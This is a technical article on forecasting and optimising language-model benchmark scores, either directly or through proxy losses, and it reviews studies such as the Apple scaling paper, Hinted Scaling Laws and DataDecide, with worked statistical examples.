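# Optimising a benchmark directly or through proxy losses when the proxies predict it about equally well

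## What it means to optimise a benchmark directly

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers build such a model mainly through pretraining, in which they feed it a large corpus, mostly web pages, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the correct next tokens receive higher probability. The standard measure of progress is the loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the correct next token, and a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gives each of them one tenth.

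Developers use benchmarks to measure abilities people care about, such as answering science questions or writing working code. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. But accuracy is hard to use as a guide during development, so developers often track a quantity that takes less compute to measure or changes more smoothly, such as the loss on a sample of text. Here, the target is the benchmark score the developer wants to raise, and a proxy is a quantity that stands in for it.

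In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that many proxies predict accuracy about equally well, and suggested that optimising the benchmark directly might then work better than optimising a proxy. Whether that follows depends on what "optimising directly" means and on what kind of prediction the proxies are good at.

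### Why developers use proxies

The obvious reason to use a proxy loss is that it is easier to compute than many benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points to evaluations that need human experts, code execution or an outside experiment to produce a grade. Computing a loss takes one pass over existing text, without the model generating anything.

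Accuracy is also noisy, and it varies even between models with the same scale and recipe. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on, which are summed up by training compute, a count of arithmetic operations. The recipe covers every other choice, above all the choice of data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models three times on the same recipe, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. For some recipes, the standard deviation between these runs reached two percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. Accuracy also fluctuates within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed one-billion-parameter models through the last 30 saved checkpoints of training and found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied across a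 range of 1.7 points. This much noise makes it hard for a developer to detect a one-point difference between two datasets.

Many small models also score near chance. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator typically computes how probable the model finds each option, takes the most probable one as its answer, and scores it 1 or 0. If training raises the probability of the correct option from 10 to 30 per cent while a wrong option stays at 35, the model has learned something but its accuracy has not changed. The problem can be worse on open-ended tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found accuracy near the floor for small and medium-sized models on GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). They switched to bits-per-byte, the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer in bits divided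 by its length in bytes, which still distinguishes models when accuracy does not.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of evaluation setups that differ in a single choice, and checks which setup's scores rose more steadily during training, were further above chance, and ranked models more consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For models of two billion parameters, accuracy won 6 per cent of its comparisons with other metrics, and the plain probability of the correct answer won 93 per cent. For larger models, of seven billion parameters and up, the figures were 37 and 63 per cent, but only three such models were tested. The criteria also reward a steady signal, which may not measure the right thing, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the case for proxies looks strongest for small models, which are the ones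 developers can afford to train in large numbers.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses held-out loss (loss on text kept out of training) as its main measure. It treats accuracy on five benchmarks as supporting evidence because accuracy was noisy for its 150-million-parameter model. The best method lowered the minimum loss from 4.015 to 3.805, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. That change might easily not show up in a few accuracy scores near chance.

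Proxies also differ in how closely they resemble the benchmark. Loss on web pages uses none of the benchmark's questions, while the probability of the correct answer is computed on those questions and differs from accuracy only in the last step of scoring. An argument against using web-page loss may therefore not apply to using the probability of the correct answer.

### Forecasting, selecting and training

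Researchers use the phrase "direct optimisation", or something like it, for three activities that have little in common in practice.

Forecasting can improve a developer's estimate of a benchmark score, but it doesn't change any model. The developer trains a series of small models to estimate what a much larger one would score. In two-stage prediction, the developer forecasts a proxy from training compute, then forecasts the benchmark score from the proxy. The direct alternative fits one curve from compute to the score. The Apple comparison was about this kind of forecasting.

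When developers select, they use the score to decide which data or which model to keep. The models still learn by predicting the next token, and developers use the benchmark only to compare the results. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, ran this kind of search once with a proxy and once with benchmark accuracy. An AI agent wrote programs that picked about 2.6 per cent of the documents in a web corpus of 400 billion tokens. The researchers trained models of 125 million parameters on a sample of each selection and returned the score to the agent, which revised its program. In one search the score was bits-per-byte on held-out text, the proxy. In the other it was average accuracy on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing, so that search optimised the benchmark directly through selection. But if the developer's real target is the accuracy of a large model, the accuracy of such a small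 model is also a proxy.

Data selection need not involve measuring a benchmark score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to a benchmark's training questions and keeps the closest. Its researchers write that one version "directly optimizes for evaluated benchmarks", although it ranks the documents without testing any model on the benchmark.

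Training on the score is the most direct way to optimise it, because the score then drives every adjustment of the model's parameters. Ordinary training follows a gradient, the slope that shows which small change in the parameters would reduce the loss. Scores such as accuracy and BLEU, which counts the word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one, change in jumps and have no useful slope. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) therefore uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole output, the score of that output serves as a reward, and an algorithm called REINFORCE makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. Training starts from a model already trained on the ordinary loss and gradually moves away from that loss. The method needs a fresh score for every batch of outputs, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) is designed to speed up this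 scoring by computing BLEU on the graphics processor.

Evidence about one of these activities does not settle the others. A forecast that is three points too high for every recipe is inaccurate, but it is a perfect guide to selection because it ranks the recipes correctly. A forecast that is always within one point looks excellent but may be useless for choosing between two corpora whose scores differ by half a point. A score used for training must give useful feedback on single outputs, many thousands of times, and keep measuring the same thing while training changes the model to raise it.

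Gains on a benchmark often don't carry over to new questions or to the wider ability the benchmark stands for, a problem called benchmark overfitting. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports something close to this even for data selection, where models aimed at standard benchmarks led on those tasks "at the cost of broader capabilities". Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general principle that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it. It applies to proxies as much as to benchmarks.

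### What a high R-squared can hide

Researchers who report that a proxy "predicts" a benchmark are usually referring to R-squared or a rank correlation. R-squared is the share of the variation in the target that a curve fitted to the proxy accounts for. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the curve, and 0 if the curve does no better than guessing the average each time. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two measures put the same models, and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Kendall's version, tau, is the share of pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Heineman and colleagues note that decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that a method ranks in the right order, is Kendall's tau on a different scale. Random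 guessing gets a decision accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0 on average.

A developer who wants to optimise a benchmark directly first has to fix the evaluation setup, because the setup alone can change how models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training corpora, on the same benchmark under two setups. One used accuracy and had the model judge each answer text without seeing the alternatives. The other used the probability of the correct answer and listed the options with letters. The setups also differed in some smaller ways. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, meaning that twelve of the fifteen pairs of models were in the opposite order.

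An invented example shows why R-squared can mislead a developer who is choosing a recipe. Suppose that each model's benchmark score and its proxy are made up as follows, with both arranged so that higher is better:

target = s + r

proxy = s + q

Here s is the effect of scale, r is what the recipe adds to the target, and q is what the recipe adds to the proxy. Let s have a variance of 100 across the models, let r and q have a variance of 1 each, and let all three be independent. The target and the proxy then each have a variance of 101, and their covariance is 100, the part they share. So

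R² = 100² / (101 × 101) ≈ 0.98.

On a chart of all the models, the proxy looks almost as good as the benchmark itself. Among models of equal scale, however, s is constant, so one score varies only with r and the other only with q. Since r and q are independent, the same proxy carries no information about which recipe is better. R-squared was high across all the models because scale moved both scores by about ten points, while the recipe moved them by about one. If the variance of s had been 1, with everything else unchanged, R-squared would have been 0.25.

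A second proxy is s + r + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 2. Its R-squared across all the models is 101/103, again about 0.98. At equal scale, its correlation with the target is only 0.58, and if all the quantities follow normal distributions, it picks the better of two recipes about 70 per cent of the time. Two proxies can therefore predict the target about equally well across scales even when only one of them is useful for choosing a recipe.

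In this example, optimising the benchmark directly can also do worse than using a proxy. The second proxy could equally be a noisy measurement of the benchmark score itself, with e as the noise. If the variance of e rose from 2 to 100, choosing recipes by that measurement would succeed about 53 per cent of the time. A proxy that captured only part of r, but with little noise, would do better.

Studies have found that loss predicts benchmark accuracy well in some cases and poorly in others. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on one corpus, repeating or paraphrasing the text in some runs, and found that average benchmark accuracy plotted against loss on held-out text fell on a single curve. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. The models came from six families, had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and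 varied in their training after pretraining. The average Spearman correlation between loss rank and accuracy on six hard benchmarks was 0.36. This is weaker evidence about training recipes than it appears, because the models also differ in scale, and the later training may have shifted their loss on web text for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A cleaner test would compare models of equal scale that differ only in their data. Magnusson and colleagues built a collection that allows this, with models trained on 25 corpora at each of 14 sizes.

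## Forecasting benchmark scores from training compute: the Apple study and later tests

Krajewski and colleagues asked whether developers forecast benchmark scores more accurately with a single direct curve from training compute or with two-stage prediction.

The Apple study used 130 training runs, the largest of which trained a 17-billion-parameter model on about 350 billion tokens of text. Most runs used the same mixture of 75 per cent web pages, 15 per cent computer code and 10 per cent worked mathematics. The twelve benchmarks covered science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ), everyday reasoning (PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande), guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), general knowledge (WebQS and TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval and LBPP). In the main analysis, every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute alone was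 enough to describe its scale.

### Many proxies, nearly the same fit

Krajewski and colleagues began by checking how closely a range of proxies tracked accuracy. Some were losses on general web text, from collections such as C4 and FineWeb. Others came from the benchmark questions themselves. These included the log-likelihood of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. For each proxy the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, with a and b setting its steepness and position:

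accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × proxy + b))

R-squared was above 0.95 for nearly every proxy. On ARC-Easy, it was 0.997 for the Brier score and 0.993 for loss on C4. The researchers concluded that developers can pick whichever proxy is cheapest or most convenient. In an appendix, they suggested that because so many proxies did about equally well, "a direct optimization of the downstream task" might work better than relying on any of them. They added that their forecasting results confirmed this.

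In the same appendix, the researchers also checked how well accuracy on each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, predicted accuracy on the whole test. R-squared was 0.99 for sociology, 0.40 for college chemistry and zero for professional law, compared with about 0.97 for loss on ordinary web text. Measuring part of the benchmark directly was therefore sometimes a much worse way to predict the whole score than using a text loss, probably because scores in the hardest subjects barely rose above guessing.

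### Two ways to draw the curve

A power law is a natural first choice for a direct forecast, because researchers already use power laws to describe how loss falls with compute. But a plain power law for accuracy can only flatten as compute grows. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, accuracy curved upwards among the smaller models and levelled off among the larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues therefore applied the power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy:

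−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive numbers that the researchers estimate separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying compute by ten halves −log Q. So if one model has an accuracy of 6 per cent, models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times its compute should reach about 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent. The gains grow at first and then shrink, which gives the S shape.

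The formula starts from an accuracy of zero, whereas a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25 per cent. For multiple-choice benchmarks the researchers corrected for this by rescaling accuracy:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

With four options, a raw accuracy of 62.5 per cent becomes a Q′ of 0.5. They estimated Q_random by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. They also tried a more flexible direct curve, the broken power law, which can change slope once and has six adjustable numbers instead of the simple law's two.

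Two-stage prediction needs a second curve, from the proxy to accuracy. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. Krajewski and colleagues used negative log-likelihood as the proxy and tried a straight line and a logistic curve to predict accuracy from it.

The researchers fitted all these curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and checked the forecasts on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In the table below, relative error is the absolute difference between the forecast and the true score, divided by the true score, and R-squared is for the runs they used for fitting.

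| Method | Mean relative error of forecasts | Mean absolute error of forecasts | Mean R-squared on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.96% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 6.35% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |
| Two-stage, linear | 6.67% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |

The direct forecasts had less than half the error of the two-stage forecasts. When the researchers moved the boundary between fitted and held-out runs, the direct curves stayed fairly accurate, but the two-stage curves had to be fitted to larger models before their errors reliably fell below 10 per cent.

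### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues put the difference down to compounding error, in which a mistake about the proxy turns into a bigger mistake about accuracy. Suppose that accuracy depends on loss through a logistic curve with a slope parameter of 10:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − L₀)))

Two-stage prediction is most sensitive to errors in the predicted loss where a benchmark is improving fastest. The curve is steepest at L₀, the loss at which accuracy is one half, and its slope there is 10/4 = 2.5. If a forecast of the loss is off by 0.02 near that point, the forecast of accuracy is off by about 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, or 5 points. An error of 0.02 would be hard to see on most charts of loss. When accuracy has already reached 95 per cent, the slope is only 10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the same error in loss changes the predicted accuracy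 by about one point.

Compounding is one possible explanation, but the direct law may have predicted accuracy better simply because its shape was closer to the true relationship. When the recipe is fixed, loss is itself a function of compute, so a two-stage forecast is also a curve from compute to accuracy. That curve has a different shape from the direct law, and researchers fit it in two pieces.

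The compounding explanation would be more convincing if the two-stage curves had matched the fitted runs at least as well as the direct curves and gone wrong only on the larger models. On average, however, they matched the fitted runs less closely. Both two-stage methods have a lower average R-squared than either direct method and a larger typical error on the fitted runs, at 1.7 and 2.3 points against 0.7 and 1.1. Despite these averages, Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-stage curves often fit better. Their example is ARC-Challenge, where the two-stage logistic curve matched the fitted runs more closely than the broken power law.

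The direct power law and the two-stage curves may also have been fitted to different data. For the power law, the researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were noisy. They don't describe doing this for the two-stage curves. If those fits included the noisy runs, the power law had an advantage unrelated to the number of stages.

### Which benchmarks the comparison covers

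The study reports two average errors for the power law, 1.96 per cent and 4.72 per cent. The higher figure is the average over all twelve benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues say the lower one also covers all benchmarks, but it matches the average of only five: ARC-Easy (2.37 per cent), ARC-Challenge (1.30), SciQ (0.55), PIQA (1.86) and HellaSwag (3.74). The same five also reproduce the 2.71 per cent reported for the broken power law and the standard deviations reported for both methods. The comparison of direct and two-stage forecasts therefore almost certainly covers only these five benchmarks, which are all multiple-choice.

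On the other seven benchmarks the power law's average error was 6.7 per cent. It was 9.7 per cent on GSM8K and 13.4 per cent on LBPP, but there are no two-stage errors to compare with these. The omission is understandable, since the probability of the correct option is an obvious proxy on a multiple-choice question, while a program that has to pass a set of tests has no equally obvious one. This is a practical reason to forecast such scores directly, but it isn't evidence of which method would be more accurate. The held-out set was also small. The published list of runs has about ten above the cut-off at 20 tokens per parameter, and three of those are the same size.

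Other benchmarks may be much less regular. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined a wider set of tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. According to a later summary in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks accuracy jumps suddenly at a certain scale, and on others it falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers. Krajewski and colleagues' simple law always rises with compute, so it cannot describe a falling score.

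### From a better forecast to a better model

Even perfect forecasts would not support the inference in the appendix, because all the methods forecast the scores of the same finished models. The researchers did not train any model on a benchmark score or use a benchmark to choose between models.

The premise that the proxies predict about equally well also gives little support for optimising the benchmark directly. With a fixed recipe, more compute lowers every text loss and raises most benchmark scores, so nearly all the proxies were bound to fit well. As the earlier example of scale and recipe showed, a proxy can have a very high R-squared across scales without indicating which recipe is better. If several proxies do predict the score equally well, a developer can reasonably choose the one that takes the least compute, but that is not a reason to abandon proxies.

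The researchers also write that their approach beats all proxy-based methods, but they ran the full two-stage forecast with only one proxy, negative log-likelihood. They reasoned that the choice of proxy would hardly matter because the fits were so similar. Yet normalised negative log-likelihood had the lowest R-squared of all the proxies on four of the five benchmarks. On ARC-Easy it left 1.1 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.35 per cent for the Brier score. A better proxy might have narrowed the gap between the direct and two-stage forecasts.

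In one part of the study, Krajewski and colleagues changed the recipe, training 44 models on C4 alone and fitting A and α again. The law described eight benchmarks well, but scores on mathematics and code stayed close to chance because C4 contains little of either. The same form of curve therefore worked for a new corpus, but with different values of A and α, and the researchers say that their forecasts hold only for a given data mixture. A developer comparing corpora this way would have to train a separate series of models on each one.

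The Apple study supports forecasting the benchmark directly when the recipe is fixed and the smaller models already score clearly above guessing. Under those conditions, direct forecasting will probably do at least as well as a two-stage method. Later work has mostly tested what happens when they don't hold.

### When small models score near zero

A direct curve is of little use if the small models all score about the same. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues studied this problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) using Delphi, an open series of language models that share one recipe and range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations of training compute. On GSM8K, every model below 10²² operations got between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the answers right, while the largest model got 25.9 per cent. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the scores of models with up to 10²⁰ operations, and its forecast for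 the largest model was 13 points too low. When they included models with up to 10²² operations, the forecast was still 12 points too low.

The Apple study's power law, which differs from this curve, would have had the same problem. Krajewski and colleagues excluded scores within five points of guessing, and that rule would have removed every Delphi model below 10²² operations. They could forecast GSM8K directly, with an average error of 5.6 points, probably because mathematics made up a tenth of their training data and raised their smaller models' scores above the guessing level.

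Van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the benchmark easier by adjustable amounts. They call the amount of help H, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. One kind of hint reveals the start of a worked solution, and another reveals the solution with some of its words hidden. A third, called logit mixing, lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. A language model scores every candidate token before choosing one, and the researchers added H times the stronger model's scores to the small model's. The stronger model was Llama 3.1 8B with the worked solution already in its prompt.

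Small models that score almost nothing alone improve steadily as H rises. The researchers found that extra help acts much like extra compute, so they fitted both together:

accuracy = S(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

S is an S-shaped curve whose floor and ceiling are also fitted. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts between help and compute. Results from a small model given hints trace the upper part of the curve, and setting H to 0 then forecasts the score of a large model without help. Using the same Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ operations, this method came within 3 points of the true score.

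The researchers also tested families of finished chat models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across these tests and GSM8K, the median error was 4.3 points for forecasts with hints and 21 points for ordinary direct forecasts. The direct forecasts could be too high or too low. The ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the model with 32 billion parameters would score close to 100 per cent on AIME, but it scored 12 per cent. The two small models' scores were near zero, so they barely constrained the curve. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

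Two-stage prediction can use a measure such as bits-per-byte, which keeps improving while accuracy is stuck. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, using bits-per-byte on the worked GSM8K solutions. When they fitted both stages to the smaller models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Bits-per-byte changed smoothly with compute, but they had to fit its relationship to accuracy using only accuracies near zero.

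They then added eleven stronger models from other developers, which gave them a sound curve for converting bits-per-byte to accuracy. The forecasts still went wrong if the fit left out enough of the larger Delphi models. In those cases the bits-per-byte forecast was slightly off, and this became a large error in accuracy because the largest model sat close to the steepest part of the curve. This is a clearer case of compounding error than the Apple study, because the curve was sound and the researchers could trace the failure to the forecast of the proxy. A developer building the most capable model yet would have no stronger models to add.

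Accuracy with hints is itself a proxy, since the developer cares about the score without hints. The successful forecasts therefore came from combining the target with a close proxy. An easier version of the benchmark is only useful if it distinguishes between small models. To show this, the researchers considered a fake hint that supplies the right answer with probability H. A model whose true accuracy is Q would score H + (1 − H) × Q, so any two models with a true accuracy of zero would get identical scores whatever the value of H. The researchers prove that such a hint adds no information to a forecast.

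Hints can help rank models as well as forecast their scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81 per cent on AIME and established their true order from 4,096 attempts per problem. One attempt per problem with hints recovered that order about as well as five attempts without. Loss on the worked solutions was less reliable, with a Kendall's tau against the true order of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05, no better than chance, for a similar group of models on Humanity's Last Exam. When scores are this low, a proxy can be more accurate than direct measurement on the same budget, but its accuracy depends heavily on which proxy is used.

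The method requires a worked solution for every problem, and logit mixing also requires a stronger model that divides text into tokens in the same way. Repeating training runs reduced the forecasting error. Over nine forecasts on Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

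Two-stage prediction can be inaccurate even when no error carries over from the loss forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to predict accuracy over the last 80 per cent of a training run from the first 20 per cent. As a baseline, they fitted a logistic curve from average loss to accuracy for each of 66 tasks and gave it the actual loss at each future point. The baseline's average error was still 3.56 points, all of which must come from the step between loss and accuracy because the loss was not forecast.

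Hu and colleagues' own method, NeuNeu, is a small neural network that predicts how a model's accuracy will develop during training. They trained it on 144 runs from Magnusson and colleagues' collection, covering six model sizes and 24 corpora. Its inputs are the model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens in a sample of text. Its average error was 1.99 points. A version that uses only the past accuracies achieved about 90 per cent of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve. The token probabilities supplied the remaining 10 per cent, and average loss added nothing.

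| Task | Logistic curve with true future loss | Past accuracy only | Past accuracy and average loss | Past accuracy and token-level probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 points | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 points | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 points | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

These results favour using the benchmark score directly, but the two methods also differ in other ways. A neural network can represent many more shapes than a logistic curve. It also uses the early scores of the run it is forecasting, whereas the logistic curve predicts the same accuracy for any two models with the same loss, whatever corpus they trained on. If a corpus is good for science questions, this shows up in the early accuracies but may not show up in the average loss. Adjusting the logistic curve to each run's early scores would have made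 the comparison fairer.

Hu and colleagues also tested the forecasts for choosing between runs. Given the first fifth of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one with the higher final accuracy 76.6 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for the logistic curve. Many of these pairs must have differed in model size, because the test runs ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and came from only a few corpora, so the figure doesn't measure how well NeuNeu compares data recipes. NeuNeu's task was also easier in one respect than the Apple study's, because it forecast the rest of a run already under way, while the Apple study forecast the scores of larger models.

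### Curves that agree on the data and then diverge

Forecasting the loss can itself go badly wrong when the target is much larger than the models in the fit. Researchers commonly describe loss with a formula of this kind:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became. To estimate the five unknown numbers, a program starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one step by step and keeps the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other solutions that match the data at least as well as this result, using four published series of models, including the one from the Apple study. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the equally good solutions gave estimates of the compute needed to reach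 a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. On the four series, the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But better optimisation may not remove the spread. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit whose compute estimates differed by a factor of 75.

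An invented pair of curves shows how this ambiguity would affect a benchmark forecast. Let C be compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run:

loss = 1.70 + 1.30 × C^(−0.25)

loss = 1.60 + 1.395 × C^(−0.22)

Between C = 1 and C = 100 the two curves are never more than 0.01 apart, a difference that noise between training runs could easily hide. At 6.7 times the largest run, the furthest that the Apple study extrapolated, they are 0.022 apart. On the logistic curve with a slope parameter of 10, that gap corresponds to between 5 and 6 points of accuracy near the midpoint. At 1,000 times the largest run the gap is 0.062, or about 15 points.

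The direct law from the Apple study avoids much of this ambiguity because it has no irreducible term. Krajewski and colleagues assume that accuracy would reach 100 per cent with unlimited compute, so they don't have to estimate where the curve levels off. Taking logarithms again turns their law into a straight line:

log(−log Q) = log A − α × log C

Because there are only two numbers to estimate, the data determine the line much more precisely. This may be a large part of why the direct forecasts were better, and it has little to do with the number of stages. However, the simple law assumes that accuracy can approach 100 per cent, which can be wrong. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's answer key is mistaken, accuracy should level off near 95 per cent, and the law will eventually forecast too high. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with an adjustable ceiling for such cases, but this reintroduces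 a number that is hard to estimate from small models. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied only formulas for loss, so it is not known how ambiguous the more flexible accuracy curves are.

Lourie and colleagues found a similar instability in real training runs. They fitted the loss formula to several different samples of 128 runs each, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, largely because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much. They advise comparing two designs at scales close to the measured ones and relying little on which curve is lower far beyond them.

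They nevertheless recommend optimising loss when the training data stays the same. They argue that models with equal loss then have roughly equal abilities, even if nobody can predict the loss at which a given ability will appear. If a change to the model lets it reach every level of loss with less compute, it should therefore also reach every ability with less compute. To test this, they compared two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. On several tasks, including ARC-Easy, models of both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss. The models were tiny, but for this kind of choice the evidence favours the proxy over direct optimisation, since the accuracy scores would have added mostly noise. Lourie and colleagues warn that the argument fails when the data changes, because two models with the same loss can then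 have quite different abilities.

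## Choosing between training corpora with small models

Loss is an unreliable guide when the data changes, so a developer choosing between corpora would ideally train a full-size model on each one and compare the benchmark scores. Few developers can afford this, so they usually train small models and assume that the best corpus for a small model will also be the best for a large one. To optimise the benchmark directly, the developer ranks the corpora by the small models' benchmark accuracy and selects the best. The alternative is to rank them by a proxy measured on the same small models.

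### The DataDecide testbed

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to check such rankings against the results of larger models. The 25 corpora include web collections such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma, and altered versions of them. Some versions leave out code or Reddit posts, some keep only the documents a quality filter rates highest, and three mix two collections in different proportions. The 14 model sizes range from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, and every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Training each combination of corpus and size from three random starts produced 1,050 models.

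The target is the average accuracy of the one-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models rank correctly. Magnusson and colleagues estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Larger models are trained on more tokens, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A model of 150 million parameters takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a target model, and a model of 4 million takes about 1/80,000.

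At the larger of these two sizes, 150 million parameters, ranking the corpora directly by the models' accuracy got about 80 per cent of the pairs right. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to several model sizes and extrapolating to the target. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute, even though ranking at a single size cannot predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow.

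Two of the eight methods predicted accuracy from compute in a single step. Their average relative error was about 43 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for the standard two-stage method. The Apple study found the reverse, but its power law has two parameters, while these single-step curves had seven to fit at once, so the shape of the curve probably mattered more than the number of stages.

### Likelihood proxies

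Magnusson and colleagues then ranked the corpora by four quantities computed from the probabilities that a small model gives to the answer options:

- the probability of the correct answer
- the total probability of all the options, right and wrong
- the correct answer's share of that total
- the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one

For most of the small models, the first two measures did at least as well as any other, including accuracy. They were clearly better on five of the ten benchmarks, and on the rest all the measures led to similar decisions. Using likelihood proxies and only 0.01 per cent of the target's compute, the researchers ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The small models' accuracy had been almost useless for ranking corpora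 on the programming benchmarks.

The total probability is informative to a developer even though it includes the probability of wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text about the subject a model was trained on. A corpus with plenty of biology raises the probability of every biological term among the options, including the wrong ones. A small model trained on it may be unable to choose between those terms, but a larger model could learn to do so from the same corpus. The margin and the correct answer's share cancel out much of this familiarity. They behaved more like accuracy, which is the target, and were the less useful proxies at small scale.

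The probability of the correct answer lost its advantage over accuracy as the small models approached the size of the target. Once they used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to be the better guide, and the probability sometimes became less reliable as the models grew. By then the small models can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy measures that ability directly.

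The programming results did not extend to mathematics. On two mathematics benchmarks, decisions stayed close to chance whichever measure the researchers applied to the small models. Decision accuracy rose above 80 per cent only when they also changed the target, ranking the large models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. Results from the small models could therefore predict something about mathematics at the larger scale. The billion-parameter models may have solved too few problems for accuracy to rank them reliably. But a developer who changes the target this way has to show that the new one still measures the ability they want.

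### Why small models' accuracy is a weak signal

Accuracy scores each answer as right or wrong, and a very small model's answers are often close to guesses. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) ranked DataDecide's corpora with models as small as 3.7 million parameters. At that size, benchmark accuracy put about half the pairs of corpora in the right order, no better than chance. Larger models can have the same problem on harder benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy drifted downwards as its training data grew from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens, while even larger models trained on the same data improved steadily.

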